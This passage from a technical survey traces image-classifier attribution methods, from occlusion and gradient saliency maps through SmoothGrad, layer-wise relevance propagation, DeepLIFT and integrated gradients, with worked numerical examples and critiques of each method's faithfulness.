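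Combining six networks reduced the test error to 14.8%. An entry that Zeiler submitted under the name Clarifai won the 2013 competition with 11.7%. In *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, Hadji and Wildes (2018) still listed why some design choices work better than others as one of the main open problems.

### Covering part of the image

A deconvnet picture concerns an activation inside the network, but Zeiler and Fergus also wanted to know whether the final classification depended on the object or on its surroundings, since a network might recognise a boat by the water. They slid a grey square across the photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. A drop in probability meant that the classification depended on the covered patch.

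This is the prediction difference of 2008 in a cruder form. The feature is now a patch of pixels, and a single value replaces the average over all the values the patch could have had:

$$p(c \mid \mathbf{x}) - p(c \mid \mathbf{x}_{\setminus i},\, x_i = \text{grey})$$

Researchers call this occlusion. It takes far less computation than sampling Shapley values for every pixel. A square 32 pixels wide that moves in steps of 8 pixels has 625 positions on a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, so the map takes 625 runs of the network.

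Zeiler and Fergus showed the results for three photographs. For each, they also found the feature map in layer 5 with the strongest response, projected it back to the image, and recorded how the map's total activity changed as the square moved.

In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the strongest feature map responded to the dog's face. Covering the face sharply reduced the probability of "Pomeranian", and if the ball was still visible, the network's most probable label became "tennis ball".

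The correct label of another photograph was "car wheel". The strongest feature map responded to the text on the car, but the probability of the label depended most on the wheel. The third photograph showed an Afghan hound among people and other objects. The strongest feature map responded to faces, but the classification depended on the dog.

The car and hound examples show why a picture of the strongest activation does not explain a decision. The classifier uses all 256 feature maps of layer 5, and later layers weight them differently for each class. Suppose, in a simplified network, that the text map has an activation of 10 and a weight of 0.1 for "car wheel", while the wheel map has an activation of 4 and a weight of 1. The text map then adds 1 to the class score and the wheel map adds 4, although the text map is more active. Someone who saw only the deconvnet picture would wrongly conclude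 that the network recognised the wheel from the text on the car.

In all three photographs, the activity of the strongest map fell when the square covered the region that the projection had shown. Zeiler and Fergus took this as validation of their other deconvnet pictures too. The test confirms that the projections were in the right place, but it does not establish that the lines and textures in them are what activated the map, because a plain crop of the same region would have passed equally well.

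They also concluded that the network locates objects and does not merely use the broad scene. That seems right for these photographs, but three examples cannot show how often it is true. Zeiler and Fergus do not explain why they chose these three or give a count over a larger set. Their grass map shows that layer 5 carries information about backgrounds, which the classifier could use for other images. The thesis adds a fourth photograph, of an ambulance, for which the output depended on many parts of the vehicle. Saturation can also cause occlusion to miss both of two wheels when either is enough for the label.

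### Do the eyes of different dogs correspond?

Older recognition systems often had an explicit mechanism for matching the parts of an object across images, such as the eyes and nose of a face. A convolutional network has none, and Zeiler and Fergus used covering to test whether it had learned one anyway. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the same part in each, for instance the left eye. For each photograph $i$ they computed how the activations of layer $l$ changed,

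$$\epsilon_i^l = x_i^l - \tilde{x}_i^l$$

where $x_i^l$ holds the activations for the original and $\tilde{x}_i^l$ those for the covered version. They then compared the signs of these changes between every two photographs and counted the disagreements. If covering the eye changes four activations by −3, 0, 1 and −2 in one photograph and by −1, 0, −2 and −4 in another, only the third sign differs, which gives a score of 0.25. A low score means that covering the part had a consistent effect.

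| Layer | Random part | Nose | Left eye | Right eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.067 ± 0.007 |
| 7 | 0.073 ± 0.014 | 0.069 ± 0.011 | 0.068 ± 0.013 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |

At layer 5, covering an eye or the nose had a more consistent effect than covering random parts. Zeiler and Fergus inferred that the network establishes some correspondence between parts. At layer 7 the difference almost disappeared, perhaps because the upper layers mainly separate one breed from another.

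The result at layer 5 could simply be due to the position of the eyes. That layer keeps the spatial layout of the image, and in portraits taken from the front, the left eyes are likely to be in roughly the same place. Covering them would then change activations at the same positions in every photograph, whether or not the network had matched one eye to another. Zeiler's thesis mentions the loss of spatial layout as a possible reason why the gap closes at layer 7, which fits this explanation. The ranges for the nose and the random parts also overlap, and there were only five dogs. The version published in 2014 omits the test.

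### The grey square as an input

Both covering tests assume that a grey square removes information and adds none. This is doubtful. The filter (−1, 1), for example, outputs zero everywhere on a uniform row of pixels with the value 10. If a grey square with the value 50 covers the middle, the row becomes 10, 10, 50, 50, 10, 10, and the filter outputs 40 at the square's left border. The square has created an edge, which later layers will process like any other.

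A drop in the probability of the correct class may mean that the square hid something important or that it introduced something misleading. As the square moved over the photograph of the Afghan hound, nine other labels became the most probable at various positions. "Academic gown" may well reflect something else in the picture. "Ice lolly" and "neck brace" are harder to explain, and the map alone doesn't show whether they came from the photograph or the square. The method can also miss an important region. A grey square on a grey road changes most pixels only slightly, so the probability may barely change even if the network relies on the road.

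Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the colour of the covering box affects how important the features beneath it appear. Their software lets the user choose a colour or fill the box with random pixel values, as Zhou and colleagues had done in 2014. Random pixels are less likely to form a shape that the network has learned, but a square of coloured noise is also unusual in a photograph, and Zintgraf and colleagues later replaced the noise with samples that fit the surrounding pixels.

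## 2013 to 2017: maps made from gradients

Covering a photograph one patch at a time takes hundreds of runs of the network, while backpropagation computes a gradient for every pixel in a single backward pass. A month after Zeiler and Fergus released their work in 2013, Simonyan and colleagues displayed these gradients as a map of the photograph.

### A derivative as an explanation

The idea is older than deep image classifiers. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, explained a prediction by the gradient of the class probability at the input $\mathbf{x}_0$:

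$$\eta(\mathbf{x}_0) = \nabla p(\mathbf{x})\,\big|_{\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{x}_0}$$

A positive entry means that a slight increase in that feature would raise the probability. Some classifiers output only a label, which has no useful derivative. For these, the researchers fitted a smooth classifier to imitate the labels and differentiated that instead.

Their most demanding test was in drug discovery. They trained a model on 2,000 chemical compounds to predict whether a compound causes DNA mutations, using counts of 142 molecular substructures as features. They then computed the gradient for each of 4,512 other compounds and ranked the features by average gradient. Chemists already knew ten of the substructures to be harmful and five to be protective. Nine of the harmful ones ranked near the top, and the tenth was rare in the data. The protective ones had an average rank of 138 out of 142.

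Individual compounds could differ from these averages. An epoxide group usually makes a compound mutagenic, but in steroids its gradient was just below zero. A ranking for the whole data set would have hidden this exception. Chemists had known since 1983 that the group does not have this effect in steroids. Because that knowledge came from outside the model, the match is better evidence than a picture that looks right.

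### The saliency map

Simonyan and colleagues began with a linear classifier, in which the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given photograph $I_0$ a linear function approximates it. This is the first-order Taylor expansion:

$$S_c(I) \approx S_c(I_0) + w^{\top}(I - I_0), \qquad w = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\bigg|_{I_0}$$

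The gradient $w$ takes the place of the linear classifier's weights. For the toy network $S = 3\max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2)$ at the point (2, 1), the expansion is $9 + 6(x_1 - 2) - 3(x_2 - 1)$. This matches the network's output of 8.4 if $x_1$ falls to 1.9, but gives −3 instead of 0 if $x_1$ falls to 0.

A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per channel, and the map needs one number. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value:

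$$M_{ij} = \max_{k \in \{\text{red, green, blue}\}} |w_{ijk}|$$

Derivatives of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 give the pixel a relevance of 0.7, the largest absolute value. The map shows where the score is sensitive but not in which direction, so it cannot separate evidence for the class from evidence against it. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggest that maps of photographs look clearer without the sign because a ball can be dark on a bright background or bright on a dark one, which reverses the sign of the derivative. The sign is informative for handwritten digits that are always white on black.

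Like the artificial class images, the maps use the class score, which avoids the probability's dependence on the other classes. The derivative of the softmax shows how that dependence would affect a map:

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i} = P_c \left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i} \right)$$

In a map made from the gradient of a class's probability, a pixel can get a large value just because it affects a rival class. The whole map also fades as the network becomes more certain. With two classes, the difference between the two score derivatives is multiplied by 0.25 when the probability is 0.5, and by about 0.01 when it is 0.99. If the map is made from the gradient of the class's score instead, a pixel that raises every class's score equally will stand out, although it has no effect on the decision.

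### Finding objects without boxes

Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps in the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet competition, in which a program must also draw a box around the object for each of its five guesses. Their network had learned only from labels and had never received a box. For each label, they turned the map into a box as follows:

1. Take the 5% of pixels with the highest relevance as samples of the object's colours, and the 30% with the lowest as samples of the background's.
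2. Divide the whole image into object and background with GraphCut, an algorithm that groups pixels by colour.
3. Keep the largest connected piece of the object and draw a box around it.

They needed the colours because a map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, such as an animal's head.

| Entry | Boxes in training | Top-5 localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient maps, 2013 | No | 46.4% |
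| Winner, 2013 | Yes | 29.9% |
| Simonyan and colleagues' own entry, 2012 | Yes | 50.0% |

These errors include wrong labels as well as wrong boxes. The network's five guesses missed the correct label for 17.7% of the validation images, so roughly 29 of the 46.4 points come from the boxes. The 2012 entry used hand-designed image descriptors, and the deep network may have beaten it through better labels alone. The gradients clearly carry information about where the object is, but it is hard to say how much, because the colour segmentation also helped locate the object and Simonyan and colleagues gave no result without it.

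### Three rules for the ReLU

The same paper compared backpropagation with the deconvnet of Zeiler and Fergus, layer by layer. Both apply the transposed filters at a convolution. At max pooling, both send the signal to the position that held the maximum, which the deconvnet records in its switches. They differ only at the ReLU. If $X$ is the ReLU's input on the forward pass and $R$ is the signal that reaches it from the layer above on the backward pass, backpropagation passes $R$ on where $X > 0$, and the deconvnet passes it on where $R > 0$.

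Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues combined the two conditions in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). They had built a network without pooling layers, in which some convolutions move two pixels at a time to shrink the array. It had a sixth of AlexNet's weights and nearly the same single-guess error on ImageNet, 41.2% against AlexNet's 40.7%. Without pooling there are no switches, and the deconvnet gave no recognisable picture for the higher layers. They reasoned that units in those layers respond to many different images, so a reconstruction needs information from the particular photograph. Their method, guided backpropagation, gets this information from the ReLUs by passing a signal on only where both $X$ and $R$ are positive.

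Four units are enough to show how the rules differ:

| Unit | Input $X$ | Signal $R$ | Backpropagation | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 2 was inactive, so a small change in its input would not affect the score, but the deconvnet still passes on a signal of 2. Unit 3 was active and lowered the score, and only backpropagation keeps this evidence against the class.

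Discarding negative signals can reverse the sign of the result. Suppose two active units both copy the value of one pixel, and the class score adds the first with a weight of 2 and the second with a weight of −3. Raising the pixel by 1 lowers the score by 1, and backpropagation correctly gives −1. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation both drop the −3 and give +2. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that their method, guided backpropagation, computes an "imputed" version of the gradient and not the true one.

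The appeal of guided backpropagation was the look of its pictures. To compare it with the deconvnet, Springenberg and colleagues added max pooling to their network after training. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches, while the deconvnet failed without them. Guided backpropagation again gave the cleaner pictures on a network that had used pooling from the start. Grün and colleagues took sharpness as a sign of a better network, because in guided maps of two photographs, networks with lower error rates had more sharply focused features.

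A sharp map is weak evidence that the method or the network works well. When Smilkov and colleagues compared four methods on photographs with two objects, guided backpropagation seemed the worst at separating the evidence for each object. Later tests showed that its maps largely reproduce the input image.

### Why the maps look noisy

A raw gradient map of a photograph is usually speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the object and the background. One possible explanation is that these pixels are central to the network's decision. Smilkov and colleagues proposed another, that the derivative fluctuates so sharply between almost identical images that its value at any one of them means little.

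They illustrated this with a single pixel. They gradually added noise to a photograph, always too faint for a person to see, and the network classified every version correctly. But the pixel's derivatives rose and fell by a large fraction of the largest derivative in the map.

A function of one variable can behave the same way. The curve $S(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(100x)$ stays within 0.01 of the line $y = x$, but its derivative, $1 + \cos(100x)$, varies between 0 and 2. Anyone who measured the derivative at one point could conclude that $x$ has no effect or twice its usual effect.

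Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, found a reason for such fluctuations in networks with random weights, before any training. A derivative is a sum over all paths through the network on which every ReLU is active. For a typical input, half of the units in each layer are active, and for two typical inputs, a quarter are active for both. At each layer, therefore, only half of the units active for one input are also active for the other. After $L$ layers, the correlation between the two gradients is

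$$\frac{1}{2^L}$$

which is about 0.001 for ten layers. In a 24-layer network with a single input, the derivative plotted against the input looked like white noise. Residual networks, which add each block's input to its output, keep more of the structure. With batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside the network, their correlation falls only as about $1/\sqrt{L}$, or 0.1 for 100 layers.

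Gradient shattering is often cited as the cause of speckled maps, but the proof covers only untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce the effect. The proof also compares gradients at different inputs, whereas speckle is a difference between neighbouring pixels of one input.

Some of the speckle has a simpler origin in the layers that shrink the array. *Smooth Deep Saliency* gives an example with a filter of 2 by 2 pixels that moves two pixels at a time:

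$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

Only one of the four weights applies to each pixel, so the gradient of the summed output is −1 at every fourth pixel and 1 elsewhere, a regular pattern unrelated to the image (*Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024)). Max pooling has a similar effect because it passes the derivative to one position in each region and leaves zeros in the rest. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) measured the fine-grained variation in the gradient after each layer and found that max pooling increased it and average pooling reduced it.

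### Averaging over noisy copies

If the derivative at one point is unreliable, an average over nearby points may be better. SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, adds random noise to the photograph $n$ times, makes a gradient map $M_c$ of each copy and averages the maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(\mathbf{x} + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

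They recommended a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest pixel values. They saw little improvement beyond 50 copies, so a map takes about 50 forward and backward passes. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still used similar settings, with 5% to 20% noise and about 50 copies.

For the wavy line above, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 spreads the samples over many waves, and the derivative averages out to 1, the slope of the underlying line. With 50 samples, the typical error is 0.1.

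As the number of copies grows, the result approaches the exact gradient of a different function. The average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla S_c(\mathbf{x} + \varepsilon)\bigr] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[S_c(\mathbf{x} + \varepsilon)\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of a smoothed network, whose score for an image is the original network's average score over noisy copies of that image. Sarpong and Commey point out that $\sigma$ sets a trade-off between stability and closeness to the original input. For example, a ReLU that receives −1 has a derivative of zero. If the noise in its input has a standard deviation of 2, the ReLU is active in 31% of the copies, and SmoothGrad gives a derivative of 0.31, which is correct for the smoothed network but not for the original network that made the decision.

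The noisy copies can also contain pixel values outside the valid range. A white pixel already has the highest value allowed, so the noise pushes it above that limit in half of the copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.62% of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to such samples.

Smilkov and colleagues judged the method by eye because they had no correct map to compare it with. In a random sample of 200 images, they found the SmoothGrad maps consistently more coherent than the raw gradient, meaning that the highlights lay on the object rather than the background. As with the boxes, coherence does not measure faithfulness. When displaying the maps, they capped the values at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels have such large derivatives that the rest of the map can appear almost black.

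Adding noise to the training images also made the maps clearer, and doing both worked best. Noise in training changes the network itself, so at least some of the speckle must depend on what the network has learned.

### Gradient noise in more recent networks

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that the speckle comes from the network's function rather than from measurement error. Using an approximation of how networks learn, they show mathematically that sharp changes in this function produce fine grain in the gradient maps. If so, replacing the ReLU's sharp corner with a smooth curve before training should give smoother maps without averaging. They tested this by measuring the maps' average spatial frequency, which is higher for grainier maps.

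| Network | Data | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, ReLU | Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 0.390 | 0.286 |
| Same design, smoothed ReLU | Imagenette | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| ResNet-50 (residual network) | ImageNet | 0.263 | 0.247 |
| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | ImageNet | 0.222 | 0.221 |

Smoothing the ReLU almost halved the frequency of the raw maps and left SmoothGrad little to remove, but the smoother networks were less accurate at the end of training. Mehrpanah and colleagues also found that network depth had little effect on the grain, while batch normalisation increased it considerably. The weak effect of depth is evidence against shattering, which depends on depth, as the main cause in trained networks, although their standard networks had only three to five layers.

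Their result can be true without making the speckle a good explanation. The waves in the wavy line are a real property of the function, and a derivative of 2 correctly gives the effect of a tiny step, but the waves never add more than 0.01 to the output. A network's sensitivity to scattered pixels may also be real and contribute just as little to its score.

Vision transformers have largely replaced convolutional networks in image classification. They cut the image into patches and mix information between them by attention, a weighted average whose weights depend on the image. In the table, SmoothGrad hardly changes the grain of the transformer's maps, though it may still change which pixels they highlight.

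Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, trace some of the instability to attention itself. Leaving out a constant, they write each layer as $F(X) = L(X)\,X$, where $L(X)$ holds the weights that the layer chose for this input. The derivative then has two parts. For a single number, the product rule gives

$$F'(x) = L(x) + L'(x)\,x$$

If $x$ is 2, the weight $L$ is 0.5 and the weight changes at a rate of 3, the layer outputs 0.5 × 2 = 1, but its derivative is 0.5 + 2 × 3 = 6.5. Only the 0.5 describes what the layer did with the input, and the other 6 comes from how the weight would change. The method drops the 6, then averages over small rotations and noise to remove the grid that the patches leave in the map.

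One test measured whether the maps pointed to the right object. On a standard vision transformer, DAVE scored 60.2%, while SmoothGrad scored 34.3%, hardly better than the 32.7% for the gradient times the input. But a map without the second part no longer measures sensitivity, and a test of location can't show which of the two quantities better explains the decision.

Gradient maps also depend on the type of transformer and on how the network was trained. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably hold for transformers. Gradient maps got worse in Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows, and the window borders can show up in the map. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) notes that networks trained on images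 altered to mislead them often have sharper and sparser gradients. A clean map may therefore come from an unusual network rather than a better method.

### A small change is not a contribution

Even a perfectly smooth gradient map would measure sensitivity, not contribution. Suppose the probability of a class depends on one feature $x$ between 0 and 1:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(x - 0.5)}}$$

The probability is 0.993 at $x = 1$ and 0.007 at $x = 0$, so the feature accounts for nearly all of the probability at $x = 1$. But the curve is almost flat there, with a derivative of only 0.07. Multiplying the derivative by the feature's value, a common way to estimate its contribution, also gives 0.07. SmoothGrad with 10% noise raises the derivative only to about 0.1, because its samples stay close to the original value.

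A gradient can also highlight things that are absent. When Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to tell handwritten twos from eights, the gradient for a two was strong in the blank places where extra lines would have turned it into an eight. This is useful for someone who wants to know how to change the label, but it would mislead a viewer who took the highlighted pixels for strokes that the classifier had recognised.

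Baehrens and colleagues knew in 2009 that the gradient is zero where the class probability peaks. They proposed using second derivatives there, which show which features matter but not the direction of their effect. Where the probability is flat, the second derivatives are zero too. For such cases they considered extending the method of Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, but expected the computation to be demanding.

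## 2015 to 2017: dividing the score among the inputs

Where a network's output has levelled off, the gradient is close to zero, even for a feature that accounts for nearly the whole prediction. Between 2015 and 2017, several groups of researchers started from the total instead. They required the relevances of all the features to add up to the network's output, or to the difference between that output and the output for a baseline $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$:

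$$\sum_i R_i = f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\bar{\mathbf{x}})$$

The usual name for this requirement is completeness.

The saturated network described earlier, $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$, is a good test. When both inputs are 1 and the baseline is (0, 0), the output is 1 and the baseline's output is 0, so there is a total of 1 to divide between the inputs. The gradient and the removal of single features again give zero for both inputs, and so does the gradient times the input, so none of these methods accounts for any of the output.

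### Passing relevance back layer by layer

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divided the score one layer at a time. In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the relevance of the output unit is the class score. Each unit $j$ then divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed. If unit $i$ has the activation $a_i$ and a connection of weight $w_{ij}$, its contribution is $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, and the basic rule is

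$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j$$

where the sum in the denominator can include the unit's bias, a constant that it adds to its input.

For example, take the inputs $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$ and a network with two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2) = 3, \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, 3x_2 - x_1) = 1, \qquad S = 2h_1 - h_2 = 5$$

The relevances of the hidden units are their contributions to the score, 6 and −1. The first hidden unit received 4 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$, a total of 3, so it passes back 4/3 of its relevance to $x_1$ and −1/3 to $x_2$, or 8 and −2. The second received −2 and 3, a total of 1, and passes back 2 and −3. The relevance of $x_1$ is therefore 10 and that of $x_2$ is −5, which add up to 5.

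The basic rule becomes unstable when a unit's contributions nearly cancel, because it divides by their sum. The epsilon rule adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum. This keeps the shares bounded, but some relevance leaks away at every layer. The alpha-beta rule avoids the leak by treating positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+} - \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_k z_{kj}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

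This notation comes from later papers. Bach and colleagues wrote a plus sign before $\beta$ and required $\alpha + \beta = 1$, which is the same rule with the sign of $\beta$ reversed.

| Rule | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 5.83 | −2.50 | 3.33 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 25 | −20 | 5 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 5 | 0 | 5 |

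All four rows explain the same score for the same input, so fixing the total evidently still allows very different attributions. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, each layer turns a relevance of $R$ into $2R$ and $-R$, so positive and negative values can build up to sizes that have little to do with the size of the score. Bach and colleagues knew that fixing the total was not enough. They define LRP as a set of constraints with many solutions, and give an example of a rule that preserves the total but gives every feature the same sign as the output.

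Researchers have often chosen between rules for practical reasons. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, favour $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ partly because they produce "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps". This is as weak an argument here as it was for guided backpropagation. Other papers mix the rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 1$ in the fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers for microscope images of tissue.

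Bach and colleagues ran one test with a known answer. They trained an older type of classifier, based on hand-designed image descriptors, to detect whether an image contained a polygon. The training labels did not say where the polygon was, and some images also contained circles. The map was positive near polygons, weakly negative near circles and close to zero elsewhere. For photographs of aeroplanes, the maps suggested that blue sky contributed to the classification. Samek and colleagues describe measuring such effects by comparing the relevance outside an object's bounding box with that inside it. For a deep network, the surroundings mattered little for aeroplanes and sheep, but much more for chairs and sofas.

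### One Taylor expansion per neuron

Bach and colleagues also tried to divide the score with a first-order Taylor expansion of the whole classifier. This requires a root point, an image near the original for which the classifier outputs zero. Such images are hard to find. The nearest one may look identical to the original, and a more distant one may not look like a photograph.

Deep Taylor decomposition, from *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), uses a separate Taylor expansion for each neuron. For example, the hidden unit $h_1 = \max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2)$ has an activation of 3 at (2, 1), and we can assume that its relevance is also 3. To find the reference point, the method shrinks only the inputs that contribute positively, here $x_1$, until the unit is about to switch off at $x_1 = 0.5$. The derivative is 2 and $x_1$ has moved by 1.5, so $x_1$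 gets a relevance of 3. Since $x_2$ has not moved, it gets 0. When several inputs contribute positively, the method shrinks them all by the same proportion, which gives the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$.

This gives LRP a mathematical justification, but only for that one rule in ReLU networks. The justification also assumes that each neuron's relevance is its activation times a constant, which is only approximately true in the lower layers. Because the reference point leaves inputs with negative contributions unchanged, the map cannot show evidence against the class. Ancona and colleagues found such evidence when they removed pixels with negative relevance from an image of a digit and the class score rose.

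### Gradient times input

Bach and colleagues presented LRP as different from any method that uses derivatives. A year later, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, proved that in a ReLU network the basic rule gives exactly the gradient times the input, provided that the denominators include the biases. For a path from input $i$ through hidden unit $j$ to output $k$, the relevance is

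$$\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{a_j} \cdot \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{a_k} \cdot a_k = a_i\, w_{ij}\, w_{jk}$$

The intermediate activations cancel, leaving the input times the product of the weights. The gradient is the sum of these weight products over all active paths. In the two-layer example, the gradient is (5, −5), and multiplying it by the inputs 2 and 1 gives 10 and −5, as in the first row of the table.

The basic rule therefore fails on $\min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$. A network can compute this function with one hidden unit:

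$$h = \max(0,\, 1 - x_1 - x_2), \qquad f = 1 - h$$

At (1, 1) the hidden unit is inactive, so it receives no relevance and passes none back. The output unit's bias absorbs the whole output of 1.

Biases cause another problem for gradient times input. Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) consider a ReLU that subtracts 10 from a single input. At an input of 9.99, both the output and the gradient times the input are zero. At 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but the gradient times the input jumps to 10.01, and the bias contributes −10. A heat map does not show the bias, so a viewer would see a large contribution to a tiny output.

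### Differences from a reference input

DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in these two papers, replaces derivatives with differences. It runs the network on the actual input and on a baseline, which they call the reference, and records how much every unit changes. The multiplier between two units is the contribution of one to the change in the other, divided by its own change:

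$$m_{\Delta x \Delta t} = \frac{C_{\Delta x \Delta t}}{\Delta x}$$

Multipliers combine along a path as derivatives do in the chain rule, so one backward pass is enough to compute them. For a linear step, the multiplier is the weight. For a ReLU, the rescale rule sets the multiplier to the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input.

In the network for $\min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$, the hidden ReLU's input falls from 1 at the baseline to −1 at (1, 1), and its output falls from 1 to 0. The ReLU's multiplier is the change in its output divided by the change in its input, −1/−2 = 1/2. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so the multiplier from each feature to the network's output is (−1) × 1/2 × (−1) = 1/2. Each feature changes by 1 and therefore gets a relevance of 1/2. The attribution is complete because the two relevances sum to 1, the change in the network's output.

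The rescale rule can still miss a feature. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$, computed as $x_1 - \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$, at (3, 1) with a baseline of zero, it gives the whole output of 1 to $x_2$ and nothing to $x_1$, although the output would be 0 without $x_1$. The 2017 paper therefore adds the RevealCancel rule, which splits the change in a ReLU's input into positive and negative parts and averages the effect of each part with and without the other already added. Here $x_1$ adds 3 to the ReLU's input and $x_2$ subtracts 1. The +3 raises the ReLU's output by 3 on its own and by 2 after the −1, an average of 2.5. The −1 lowers it by 0 on its own and by 1 after the +3, an average of 0.5. Because the function subtracts the ReLU's output from $x_1$, $x_1$ gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and $x_2$ gets 0.5.

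Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on simulated DNA sequences into which they had inserted two short patterns at known positions. One of the network's tasks was to detect whether both patterns were present. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and the rescale rule sometimes gave one of the patterns no positive relevance, even though the answer depended on both. RevealCancel corrected this, but in the convolutional layers it also gave relevance to random letters, so the best results came from using it only in the fully connected layer. The test is informative because the right answer was known, but this choice of rules suited one small network, and with DeepLIFT, as with LRP, the user must choose a rule for each layer.

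### Integrating the gradient along a path

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) objected to this dependence on the network's internal structure. They argued that two networks with the same output for every input should get the same attributions, a condition they call implementation invariance. Training can produce different weights for the same function, and an explanation should not depend on which weights it produced.

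DeepLIFT violates this condition. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that compute the same function:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; \max(0, x_1) - 1 - \max(0, x_2)\bigr) \quad \text{and} \quad \max\bigl(0,\; \max(0, x_1 - 1) - \max(0, x_2)\bigr)$$

At (3, 1) both networks output 1, but the rescale rule gives relevances of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network and 2 and −1 for the second. Some versions of LRP have the same fault. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, LRP gives both inputs a relevance of 0 in the earlier network for $\min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$, but 1/2 each in a network that computes the same function in the form $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) - \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$.

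Their own method, integrated gradients, uses only the gradients of the function. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that each feature has moved:

$$R_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(\bar{\mathbf{x}} + t(\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}})\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

For $\min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$, the line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Both derivatives are 1 until the halfway point, where the sum of the inputs reaches 1, and 0 after that. Each derivative averages 1/2 along the line, so each input gets 1/2.

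A sum over 20 to 300 points usually approximates the integral to within 5%, although a translation network needed up to 1,000. Users can check whether they have taken enough points by adding up the relevances, which should equal the change in the output. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (Alber, 2019) compares methods on one photograph, and uses 32 gradient evaluations for integrated gradients and counts 3,136 runs of the network for occlusion.

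Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method with axioms, four of which closely match Shapley's conditions: completeness, dummy (a feature with no effect gets zero relevance), linearity (the relevances for a sum of networks are the sums of the relevances for each network) and symmetry (features with the same role and values get equal relevances). Another axiom, sensitivity, requires a feature to get nonzero relevance if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and give different outputs. Completeness already guarantees this.

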